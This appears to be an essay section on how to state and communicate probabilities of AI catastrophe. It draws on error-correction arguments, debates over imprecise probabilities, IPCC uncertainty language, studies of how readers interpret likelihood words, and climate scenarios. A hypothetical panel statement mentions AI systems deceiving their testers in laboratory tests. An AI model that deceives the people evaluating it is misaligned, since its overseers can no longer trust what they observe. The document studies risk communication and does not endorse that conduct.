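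A 1% chance of serious error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Their best example is the safety case for an earlier collider at Brookhaven. One influential analysis put the chance that the collider would convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, which is weak evidence because nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Their corrected figure was lower,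 under one in a trillion a year. The collider was safe even though the argument was flawed, which is why the formula needs a separate term for the risk if the argument fails.

The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. Allowing the same 1% chance of being badly wrong, and the same 1% risk of extinction in that case, would raise it to 0.01%, close to the AI experts' 0.02%. But this correction is meant for the output of an argument. A forecaster's probability should already allow for error, though it is unclear whether the superforecasters' did. Anyone who holds a figure that low has to believe that the chance of being badly wrong, multiplied by the risk of extinction if they are, is below one in a million.

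Very high estimates need to be corrected downward to allow for flaws in the argument behind them. Suppose an argument makes doom 99.99% likely, which is Yampolskiy's figure. Someone who gives that argument a 5% chance of being flawed, and would put the risk at 50% if it were, should estimate about 97.5%. Yampolskiy's 99.99% and LeCun's "under 0.01%" leave equally little room for error, about one chance in 10,000.

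In the middle of the scale, a small chance of error hardly matters. A 10% estimate with the same two allowances becomes 9.9%. But arguments about AI takeover are much easier to get wrong than arguments about particle physics. If a reader thinks Carlsmith's argument for 5% has a 50% chance of being flawed, their total depends heavily on the probability they would assign without it. The total is 2.75% if that probability is 0.5%, and 12.5% if it is 20%.

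Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can calculate the chance that it is mistaken, or the risk if it is, so any allowance for error is a guess. They are right, but leaving out the allowance amounts to guessing that the chance of error is zero. A second argument that doesn't depend on the first can shrink the allowance. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider found one for black holes. Theory predicts that the black holes would evaporate, and the physicists also showed that dense stars have survived the same process for far longer than they could if black holes that didn't evaporate were dangerous. In AI, someone might expect safety both because systems won't seek power and because people could switch them off. If each reason has a 10% chance of failing and they are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. If both rely on the belief that AI systems will stay less capable than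 people, they will tend to fail together.

### The case for giving a range

So far we have assumed that everyone has a single probability, however shaky. Many philosophers think this asks too much of people with poor evidence. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives a well-known example. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? No number seems right, and more intelligence wouldn't help, because the evidence is too unspecific to support one. Elga goes on to reject the conclusion that people with such evidence needn't have a single probability.

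An imprecise probability represents a belief by a set of probabilities, such as every value from 10% to 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the set as a committee in which each member has a precise opinion that the evidence allows. James Joyce argues that unspecific evidence should be represented by the range of opinions across the committee, not by one member's opinion. Isaac Levi held that declining to name a number can be a clear-headed judgment that the evidence doesn't justify one. Peter Walley considered lack of information the most important reason for imprecision.

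Two coins illustrate the case for giving a range instead of a single probability. You have seen one coin land a hundred times, about half of them heads, and know nothing about the other except that it may be biased. If you must give a single probability of heads, it is 50% for each, yet most people would feel much better informed about the first coin. On a range view, the first coin's probability is 50% and the second's is anything from 0% to 100%.

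Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference lies in how much new evidence would change each belief. Ten heads in a row would move your estimate for the unfamiliar coin a long way and barely affect your estimate for the familiar one. The difference between Ruth and Sam can be described in the same way, without ranges. This reply works as a description of firmness, but it doesn't justify many people's preference for betting on the familiar coin, because a single bet at 50% is worth the same on either.

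### Elga's argument and the replies

Elga objects that ranges permit foolish sequences of bets. Suppose Nadia's probability for some AI disaster (one that leaves people alive to settle the bet) ranges from 1% to 30%. A bookmaker offers her £12 for a ticket that pays £100 if the disaster happens. She knows that, whatever she decides, he will then offer to sell her an identical ticket for £8. If she accepts both offers, the tickets cancel and she gains £4 for certain.

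Selling the bet at £12 looks good to members of her committee who put the probability below 12%, and bad to those who put it above. Buying at £8 looks good to members above 8% and bad to those below. If she follows the natural rule that an offer is optional when the committee disagrees, she may turn down first one offer and then the other, and so miss a certain £4. Nobody with a single probability would turn down both, since any number is below 12%, above 8% or both.

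Elga considers several ways to repair the rule. Nadia could bet as if her probability were the midpoint of her range, 15.5%. But if the evidence can't justify a precise probability, it seems odd for it to justify a price of exactly £15.50. She could let her first choice narrow her range, but then turning down a bet would change her opinion about AI without any new evidence. Or she could treat her earlier refusal as a reason to accept the second offer. Elga replies that if Nadia cares only about money, the second offer has the same consequences whether or not she received the first.

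In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga withdrew part of the argument, accepting that it fails against one rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst case across the range. Under this rule, Nadia can foresee that if she sells at £12, she will want to buy at £8 to cover herself, which guarantees £4. If she refuses to sell, she will refuse to buy too and get nothing. So she sells and then buys. But the rule sometimes requires a person to pay to *avoid* relevant information, which is strange for a rule meant to manage ignorance. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga had not shown that every rule for ranges fails.

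Others reject his starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that allow Nadia to refuse both offers. The encyclopedia adds that the lack of a good rule for deciding with ranges would be a problem for decisions but would not show that the beliefs are wrong. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts, 2013) treats imprecise belief as a kind of vagueness, like the lack of a sharp boundary between bald and not bald.

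The dispute continues, and it matters outside philosophy. The 2026 forum post *subjective probabilities should be sharp* sides with Elga and uses his conclusion to dismiss an argument that we have no impartial reason to prefer any action over another, because the long-term effects are too uncertain to compare. Elga's claim is more modest than his title suggests. He says that a perfectly rational person would have a precise probability, but leaves open that several different ones might be reasonable on the same evidence. So he could accept that 1%, 10% and 30% are all defensible figures for AI catastrophe, but he would deny that one person can rationally hold all three at once.

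### What "between 1% and 30%" would commit someone to

An honest person could give such a range, but they would need to explain it, because it can mean at least three things. The speaker may have weights over the possibilities, as in the table above, and so could state a mean. They may think that informed people could reasonably give any figure from 1% to 30%. Or, like Nadia, they may have no opinion that distinguishes between the figures in the range. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a range can always be condensed into a single, clearer number. That holds for someone who has weights, but Nadia would say that she has none.

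Even Nadia's range is informative. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that someone who puts a chance between 25% and 50% considers the event at least as likely as two heads in two coin flips, and at most as likely as one head in one flip. In the same way, "between 1% and 30%" commits Nadia to buying a ticket that pays £100 if the catastrophe happens when the price is below £1, and to selling one when it is above £30, but to neither at prices in between. Her range rules out LeCun's figure, and also Irving's 50% if she and Irving mean the same event.

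A range of 0% to 100% would rule out nothing, and no evidence could change it, because each member of the committee updates separately and the members who start at 0% and 100% never move. Evidence can move Nadia's range of 1%–30%, but it may also widen it. Evidence that is four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not would move her range to about 4%–63%. The range widens because the members agree about what the evidence means but started far apart.

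Ranges are also hard to grade. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, any scoring rule that never gives a forecaster a reason to misreport a range must give every forecast the same score. A tournament therefore can't reward honest ranges the way it can reward honest single numbers with the Brier score.

In a public statement, it is usually most informative to give a number and say how firm it is, as in "about 10%, but a year of good research could take me anywhere from 1% to 30%". Listeners can then set odds for a bet, judge roughly what research might be worth, and hold the speaker to the estimate. People who have a range but no single number within it should say so instead of inventing a midpoint. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes a similar view of policy, arguing that people managing risks often have to work with imprecise and contested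 probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice.

Speakers may worry that admitting this much uncertainty will make them look unreliable. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, which covers research on public reactions to uncertain figures, reports that people who see the uncertainty stated as numbers become less confident in the figure, as they should, but don't lose trust in its source.

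## Likelihood words and confidence levels from climate assessment

The IPCC has a common method for reporting how probable something is and how well founded that judgment is. O'Reilly (2022) traces its history in *Uncertainty*. In the first assessment, only the physical scientists rated their certainty, and in the fourth, each working group could still choose its own approach. An independent review in 2010 recommended a common one. That July, authors from across the working groups met in California and agreed on four pages of rules, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) published as the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The sixth assessment used the same note.

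### Two scales

The likelihood scale assigns a probability range to each of seven terms. The last column of the table lists some well-known AI estimates, each beside the narrowest term that fits. The estimates cover different events and dates, so their order doesn't show who is most worried.

| Term | Probability | AI estimates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Yampolskiy's 99.99% |
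| Very likely | 90–100% | |
| Likely | 66–100% | Williams's reported 70%, if there is no regulation or slowdown |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Irving's 50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Amodei's 25%; the 25% median among AI safety leaders |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | The 5% median in AI Impacts' survey |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100; LeCun's "under 0.01%" |

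The ranges overlap on purpose. "Likely" extends to 100%, so an event with a 95% chance is both likely and very likely. The boundaries are also fuzzy. Authors who know enough to give a range such as 90–95% should state the range instead of the word.

Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and authors choose one based on two ratings. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion. No formula converts the two ratings into a confidence level, though more evidence and more agreement should raise it. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only the two ratings.

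The IPCC, like Friedman and Zeckhauser, separates confidence from probability. Its confidence scale covers two of their three parts of confidence, the reliability of the evidence and the range of opinion, but not how far new information would move the estimate. Ruth and Sam, who both said 5% but would react differently to a failed alignment test, could therefore get the same confidence rating.

Authors also have to write a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that explains how they judged the evidence and agreement behind each key finding. It may include their assumptions and how they reconciled different kinds of evidence. Carlsmith's report is the closest thing to a traceable account for a p(doom) figure, and Hubinger's post did not include one.

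### How precise a statement may be

The note's most useful rule for AI lists six situations, lettered A to F, and limits how precise authors may be in each. The AI questions in the last column are illustrations.

| | What the authors can determine | What they may report | A question about AI that might belong here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Little: the variable is ambiguous, or they can't measure the processes behind it or know them poorly | Evidence and agreement only | Would a system that could overpower people do so? |
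| B | The direction of an effect but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement | Does weaker oversight make loss of control more probable? |
| C | An order of magnitude | The same, and confidence in any assumption that matters a great deal | How much will AI-assisted fraud cost next year? |
| D | A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence | How long a software task will AI agents finish in 2028? |
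| E | The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high | Will AI models pass a particular exam next year? |
| F | A whole probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, for which confidence should be high or very high | How much computing power will chip makers sell next year? |

Under rules E and F, authors need good grounds before they state a probability, whereas an interviewer asks for P(doom) first and may never ask about the grounds.

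The seventh assessment, now in progress, seems to be keeping these rules. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for an IPCC workshop that February, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements, although one aim of the workshop was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen uncertainty assessment. The physical science volume's authors met in Tanzania in November, after outside experts had reviewed their first draft (Davies, *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3*, 2026). Governments have still not agreed when the assessment's reports will appear (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). New rules would now reach many authors halfway through their drafting, so a change in this assessment looks improbable.

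Participants at a 2023 workshop at the University of East Anglia suggested rewriting the rules to work across disciplines. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (2026), Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, recommend basing confidence on systematic reviews in assessments of climate policy. They say that confidence statements often rest on expert judgment instead of a process that others could repeat.

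Skea and colleagues also point to GRADE, a framework for rating how certain a body of evidence is. Its users look for bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, unpublished studies and indirectness. For AI takeover, indirectness would probably lower the rating the most, because the tests are run on today's models rather than on systems that could overpower people.

### "More than 10% within a decade" under these rules

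No IPCC term covers the range "more than 10%". But "very unlikely" means 0–10%, so Hubinger is claiming that extinction by AI within a decade is *not* very unlikely. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest stating both the chance of harm and the chance of avoiding it, because people react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. Hubinger's estimate gives humanity less than a 90% chance of avoiding extinction by AI over the next ten years.

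An IPCC author could not publish either version. Both state the probability of an event, which rule E allows only with high confidence. There is no good reference class or tested model, and estimates differ by factors of thousands. The evidence is therefore limited and agreement is low, which puts the question under rule A.

Rule E lets authors derive a probability from expert judgment, and rule F lets them derive one from a formal survey of experts, but both rules require high confidence. AI Impacts' survey and the 2022 tournament both produced distributions of expert opinion. However, a survey whose median doubles when the wording changes can't justify high confidence.

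A better objection is that IPCC authors don't always follow the rule. In one sentence, they called it "very unlikely" that the average temperature for 2016–2035 would be more than 1.5°C above the 1850–1900 level, then added "medium confidence". By that precedent, an AI panel could call extinction within a decade "unlikely (low confidence)", and the word "unlikely" would at least exclude the highest estimates.

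The note bars authors from using "about as likely as not", its term for probabilities around 50%, to express a lack of knowledge. Someone who says 50% because they have no idea whether AI will destroy humanity should instead report limited evidence and low agreement. Irving may have reasons for his 50%, in which case the term would suit his belief, but a listener can't tell from the number alone whether he does.

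Conditional findings get separate ratings for the cause and the effect. Christiano expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. A panel would first rate the evidence that anyone will build it that way, and then the evidence for what would follow. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend this especially when the cause is doubtful but the consequence is grave and well established. It would stop a reader from rejecting the whole warning because superintelligence seems remote. (The panel deals with uncertain emissions in a related way, by working out what would follow from each scenario without saying how probable the scenario is.)

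They also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to earlier estimates. To counter this, they suggest that each author write down a judgment before the group discusses it. This would help less than usual on an AI panel, whose members would have been reading one another's p(doom) figures for years.

Here is an illustration of what such a panel might write about AI takeover. The ratings are not the findings of any real body.

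> In laboratory tests, some AI systems have deceived the people testing them (*robust evidence, high agreement*). Deploying much more capable systems before alignment methods improve would raise the risk of an AI takeover (*medium confidence*), but the authors cannot estimate by how much. They disagree about whether, by 2036, companies will build systems able to overpower humanity (*medium evidence, low agreement*). If companies did build them with today's methods, the authors do not know whether people would stay in control (*limited evidence, low agreement*). They therefore give no probability for a takeover by 2036. Experts' published figures for related outcomes range from below 0.01% to above 99%. The authors cannot rule out a takeover, and its effects would be lasting.

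A real panel would have to defend each rating in a traceable account. Even so, the statement is clearly more useful than a percentage because readers can see that people disagree least about what models do now and most about whether people could control much stronger ones. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also differed most on the question of control.

But LeCun and Irving could both agree with the last four sentences. Nobody could score the statement, because "limited evidence, low agreement" is compatible with any outcome. A minister deciding whether to spend £6 billion on a safeguard would also find it hard to use, because the minister needs at least a rough idea of whether the risk is nearer 10% or 0.001%, and the panel would have refused to give one.

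### The bottom of the scale

Even if an AI panel had enough evidence to use the likelihood scale, the scale would be too coarse at the low end, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 1%. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction by AI were 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. Both would get the same term, though they differ by a factor of 3,800. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 82 million deaths in expectation, and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,200. A government might reasonably restructure an industry to prevent the first risk and do very little about the second.

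US intelligence analysts' terms are even less suited to the job. The lowest, "almost no chance", means 1–5%, so they have no term for anything rarer.

The scale's defenders can fairly reply that the note does not confine authors to the seven terms and encourages them to report the tails of a distribution, meaning its extreme and improbable ends. Mastrandrea and colleagues explain that risk depends on consequences as well as probability, so an improbable outcome can matter a great deal if it is vast or irreversible. They ask for numbers where possible and a qualitative assessment otherwise. An AI panel following this advice could write "about 0.01%" or discuss takeover at length without choosing a term.

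This works best for quantities such as sea level that have a distribution with a tail. Authors can estimate the middle of the distribution from models and records, then ask how much further the sea might rise. A takeover either happens or doesn't, so the nearest equivalent is a scale of harm like the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO project, where extinction would lie far out in the tail. As with the two forecasters who agreed about thousand-death incidents, knowing the middle of that distribution may help little in estimating its tail.

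Climate scientists have also had trouble reporting tails. O'Reilly describes how the fourth assessment left the rapid flow of ice sheets out of its estimates of sea-level rise and noted only that it had done so. Levees built for the middle of the projected range will be very different from levees built for the upper end. The fifth assessment's advice was to consider tail events.

She also argues that because key findings are supposed to carry calibrated language, knowledge that authors can't rate in this way tends not to count as key. This criticism applies strongly to AI, where a summary could omit takeover for the same reason and keep well-measured harms such as biased hiring software. The rules offer some protection, since authors may present low-confidence findings in areas of major concern, which would surely include extinction, if they explain why.

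### What readers take the words to mean

Calibrated words are useful only if readers understand them as the authors do, and mostly they don't. David Budescu and colleagues showed members of the public sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the authors meant. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) summarises one of these experiments, in which the average answers were 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", although the IPCC puts these words on opposite sides of its scale.

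Giving people the table didn't help. Their best estimates fell within the official range 21% of the time with the words alone, 19% with the table and 30% when the range appeared in brackets after the word. In another of the experiments, people clicked on a link to the table only one time in eight. Readers' estimates again leaned towards 50% in 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages, and putting the numbers next to the words again brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticises an IPCC summary for policymakers for omitting the numbers.

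Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with 924 people, most of them Australian, using sentences from US intelligence reports. They measured how far each person's range for a term overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

| How people saw the official ranges | Average overlap |
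|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% |
| Through a link to a table | 39% |
| By moving the mouse over the word | 40% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people who had the link clicked on it. The results with brackets were much better than in Budescu's experiments. Wintle and colleagues think one reason is that the intelligence ranges don't overlap, whereas the IPCC's "likely" includes 99%, which few people would guess.

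Suppose that an AI panel estimates a risk of 12% and reports it as "unlikely". Readers like those Budescu studied would take that to mean 44%, and Wintle's participants put the word at 29% on average. The word would therefore exaggerate the risk, even if the panel chose it to avoid the alarm that a percentage causes. Extinction could be different, since people may find it so implausible that they read the word as a lower probability. They may also adjust their reading for the severity of extinction, as Mastrandrea and colleagues warn. Readers probably wouldn't all adjust in the same direction, because Budescu found that people's reading of the climate terms depended partly on their ideology and their beliefs about climate change.

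Researchers found that people interpret a likelihood term more accurately when its range has two ends, such as 0–33%, than when it has one, such as "below 33%". Hubinger's "more than 10%" has one end. If he meant 10% to 25%, writing that would have been clearer.

Some intelligence analysts have resisted numbers because a percentage looks like a scientific measurement, an objection critics also make to p(doom). One Canadian unit tried them anyway from 2004 to 2011, writing phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members were reluctant at first but got used to it, and the head of the trial reported that people paid more attention to the judgments. Unlike forecasters of AI extinction, the unit's analysts could find out whether they had been right, because they forecast events such as whether a country would start a war within six months.

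Numbers alone can also mislead. In November 2023, the hosts of the podcast *Hard Fork* asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom). She said she had to stay an optimist and put it at about 15%. That is a little less than the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, which few people would call optimistic odds.

A single remark is weak evidence, and Khan may have understood the number. She may have meant only that 15% was lower than the figures she had heard from others. In that case the number, much like the word "unlikely," showed where she stood relative to other people, and a listener who took it literally would misunderstand her mood. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, in which the public's answers depended heavily on whether people used odds or percentages, is better evidence. Writing "15%, or about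 1 in 7" is easy and gives readers both forms.

### What the panel's own authors take them to mean

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, describe a 2018 survey of experts contributing to the sixth assessment. They asked the experts what range of probabilities they would attach to "likely" and "very unlikely", each with either high or medium confidence, and checked whether the answers lay within the official ranges.

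| Term and confidence | Answers within the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

This test is strict, since someone who took "likely" to mean 60–90% would fail it. It is more troubling that the experts moved both ends of their ranges towards 50% when confidence was medium instead of high, although the likelihood and confidence scales are supposed to be separate.

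Readers who hear "very unlikely" from people who aren't sure of their evidence are right to allow for error, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recommend. So "exceptionally unlikely (low confidence)" would be a poor way to report a one-in-a-million risk of AI takeover. Many readers would reasonably conclude that the risk was much higher, and the writers would have no control over how much higher.

The survey also shows a strong temptation to claim too much. Kause and colleagues asked experts what level of confidence they would assign to a finding with low evidence and low agreement. The rules call for assigning none, but only 12% of the experts chose that answer. Since so few climate experts followed this rule, AI researchers, who are used to stating percentages, seem unlikely to do better.

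About 81% of the physical scientists reported following the note always or very often, compared with 53% of the social scientists and 50% of the engineers. One respondent complained of having to fit findings about choice, values and behaviour into the confidence language. Forecasts of AI takeover depend heavily on what companies, governments and AI systems will choose to do, so they seem closer to the social scientists' subject matter than to the physical scientists'.

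Climate assessments have used the confidence and likelihood scales inconsistently for years. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood examined three special reports that followed the fifth assessment and interviewed authors. He found that the reports increasingly used confidence terms, and that critics were still right to call the distinction between the scales unclear. According to Kause and colleagues, some of the authors he interviewed treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others used confidence to judge how good a likelihood estimate was. An AI panel that borrowed the scales would need to settle how they relate before it wrote anything.

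### How international AI assessments handle it

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and experts nominated by some 30 countries help to oversee it. It uses ordinary prose instead of a fixed likelihood scale. The first full edition, published in January 2025, reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because of its severity. The 2026 edition also describes expert disagreement and gives no probability of its own for loss of control.

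This amounts to the IPCC's "low agreement" with the main positions spelled out, which is more informative than the label alone. But Bengio and his co-authors don't rate the evidence behind each finding on a common scale, as the IPCC does. "Some experts" could mean three people or three hundred, and "likely" could mean 55% or 95%. They could make the likelihood words clear by printing probability ranges beside them, and citing surveys such as AI Impacts' could help show how many experts hold a view.

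In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members will produce a yearly summary report. The resolution doesn't prescribe a likelihood scale, so the choice is left to the members. They could adopt the IPCC's A-to-F rule without its seven likelihood terms. The rule would let them give probabilities for near-term questions, such as what AI models will be able to do next year, and keep them from inventing a probability for AI takeover.

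The IPCC's experience suggests that a panel assessing AI risk should also expect arguments about the vocabulary itself. Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line. O'Reilly recounts that in 2021 Saudi Arabia's delegate objected to the word "dominant" because it was not calibrated language, and repeatedly asked for uncertain or unquantified statements to be clarified or removed. German delegates wanted stronger wording, and asked why the authors had called something "virtually certain" when they could have stated it as a fact. In similar negotiations over AI, a government that wanted takeover left out of the summary could cite the panel's own rating of "limited evidence, low agreement".

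## Scenarios and conditional probabilities

When the IPCC can't give a probability, it can still work out what would follow from each of several assumptions. It has done this with greenhouse gas emissions since its first assessment, using scenarios, which are coherent descriptions of possible futures that aren't meant as forecasts. In 2001 climate researchers began to argue publicly about whether scenarios should also have probabilities, and both sides' arguments apply to p(doom).

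### The emissions scenarios of 2000

For the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000, six modelling teams wrote 40 scenarios. They started from four storylines, short accounts of how societies might develop over the century. One, called A1, combined high economic growth with rapid technical change. The teams turned each storyline into figures for population, output and energy use, and calculated the resulting emissions. In one scenario the world emits 30 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100, and in another about 5 billion.

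The teams called all 40 scenarios "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". When users asked for fewer scenarios, the teams picked one "marker" scenario for each storyline but said the markers were no more probable than the others. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, defended the decision not to assign probabilities. They argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely.

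One of their reasons was that future emissions depend on human choices, and people may choose differently after reading a forecast. Researchers call this reflexivity. It doesn't arise with eclipses, which a prediction can't affect, but a forecast of high emissions could turn out wrong partly because it frightened governments into cutting them.

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, disagreed. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarises his argument that if experts don't supply probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably make up their own, without the techniques experts can use to control well-known biases. As he predicted, climate modellers who needed a probability distribution for future warming in July 2001 treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely.

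Counting scenarios in this way gives odd results. Seventeen of the 40 belonged to the A1 storyline and only six to A2, which had much higher emissions than some of the others. Giving each scenario equal weight would put A1 at about 43% and A2 at 15%, simply because the teams had written more versions of A1.

Expert probabilities also have drawbacks. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, argue that officials tend to believe whichever experts' probabilities suit their own values and priorities. They also warn that people treat a probability distribution as a fact about the world when it may only summarise assumptions. They accept probabilities for quantities that researchers have data and models for, such as how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles, but find them less convincing for social and economic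 change.

*Global-Change Scenarios*, a 2007 report for the US Climate Change Science Program, takes a middle position. Probabilities are most useful when scenarios differ in one quantity, such as total emissions, because the gap between two values is clear. They are least useful for detailed stories about society, because nobody can say exactly where one story stops and the next begins. P(doom) is hard to place because it concerns a single event, which should suit a probability, but the event could happen in many ways that involve people's choices.

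### When a forecast changes the outcome

According to the same 2007 report, reflexivity matters a lot only if a forecast strongly affects what its readers do and their actions strongly affect the outcome. Few readers of an emissions report control much of the world's energy system. AI forecasts come closer to meeting both conditions, because a handful of companies build the most capable systems, some of the people who publish estimates work for those companies, and a few governments could regulate them. It is less clear that decision-makers in these companies and governments respond to estimates. The companies have kept building these systems even though prominent researchers have been giving estimates of 10% or more since 2023.

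If governments respond strongly enough to a published estimate, no single figure can be right. Suppose that governments will restrict AI only if experts put the risk of catastrophe above 10%, and that the risk is 15% without restrictions and 2% with them. If the experts publish any figure above 10%, governments act and the risk falls to 2%. If they publish 10% or less, governments do nothing and the risk is 15%. But the experts can publish both numbers, "15% without restrictions and 2% with them", and these stay correct whatever governments do.

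With a gentler response, a correct single figure does exist. Suppose the risk is 20% if nobody publishes an estimate, and each percentage point in a published estimate lowers it by half a point. Publishing 20% would then reduce the risk to 10%. The figure *p* that allows for its own effect satisfies

*p* = 20% − *p*/2,

so *p* is about 13.3%. To find it, the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react, which nobody knows for AI. The reaction could also go the other way, if a forecast that superintelligence is close persuades a company or a government to hurry so that a rival doesn't get there first.

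So Grubler and Nakicenovic have a good argument against publishing one overall p(doom), but it applies only weakly to probabilities that are conditional on what people do. It also isn't a reason to prefer stories without numbers, since a vivid account of human extinction could alarm a government just as much as a percentage could.

One reason Schneider's argument is stronger for AI is that made-up numbers are already in circulation. A panel that declined to give a probability would leave its readers with Hubinger's 10% and Huang's 0%. But Schneider also assumed that experts could do better than their readers. After months of structured discussion in the 2022 tournament, the estimates of AI experts and superforecasters still differed by a factor of eight. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that people trust a number more than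 a verbal judgment because numbers usually come from some sound method. An official p(doom) might therefore replace many guesses with a single, more authoritative guess. Schneider's argument is stronger for questions such as how fast AI will improve, where experts' forecasts have at least been scored, than for whether people would lose control of it.

Who is using the forecast matters too. *Global-Change Scenarios* distinguishes people who can influence emissions from people who can only prepare for the results. An engineer designing a sea wall can't change world emissions and can sensibly allow for the cuts that governments will probably make, but a minister deciding whether to make those cuts can't assume them. A minister who left out the high-emissions futures because governments will act, and then concluded from the remaining ones that action was unnecessary, would be contradicting their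 own assumption.

People can easily take a low p(doom) to mean that prevention is unnecessary, even when the estimate assumes prevention efforts. The founder of 15.ai put the probability of extinction by 2100 at under 1% after allowing for human efforts to prevent it. A city could reasonably use a figure like that in emergency planning, but a government could not cite it as a reason to skip those efforts.

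### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

The climate scenario RCP8.5 is an example of what can happen when readers supply a missing probability themselves. It was the highest of the emissions pathways that climate modellers adopted after 2011. In it, emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. According to *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026), the scenario's designers meant it as a high-end case even among scenarios in which governments make no further effort to limit climate change, at about the 90th percentile of those available.

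Many people nevertheless came to treat RCP8.5 as the expected future. *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) noted that a sizeable portion of recent research on climate impacts had focused on it and that people frequently called it "business as usual". Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

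Researchers eventually attached likelihoods to the emission scenarios anyway. In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) asked experts to judge how likely the scenarios were. A year later, Hausfather and Peters published a chart that labelled RCP8.5's successor "highly unlikely", as PCIC's *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021) describes. In 2022 the IPCC wrote, in a passage reproduced in Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*, that such scenarios help to explore high-end risks but are not typical business-as-usual projections.

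In April 2026, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues set out the scenarios for the next IPCC assessment in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They include a high case, a medium case that follows current policy and low cases that meet international agreements. They dropped the old top pathway, RCP8.5, as implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions. President Trump then posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", although RCP8.5's designers had not presented it as a prediction.

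The misreading also distorted estimates of how much policy and technology have reduced expected warming. The new medium scenario leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, which is 1.7°C less than RCP8.5, the worst case. But the average of the baseline scenarios was about 3.5°C, so Hausfather and colleagues put the progress from policy and technology at about 0.7°C, though they add that nobody can know where the world was heading. Measuring from the worst case makes the improvement look more than twice as large.

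Williams's reported estimate of a 70% chance of extinction without regulation or a slowdown could lead to the same two mistakes. If governments regulate AI and nothing terrible happens, critics may cite the 70% as a failed prediction, ignoring the condition attached to it. Campaigners may say that regulation cut the risk by 70 points, but one person's estimate is not enough evidence that the risk had been that high.

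### Storylines and outcomes of unknown probability

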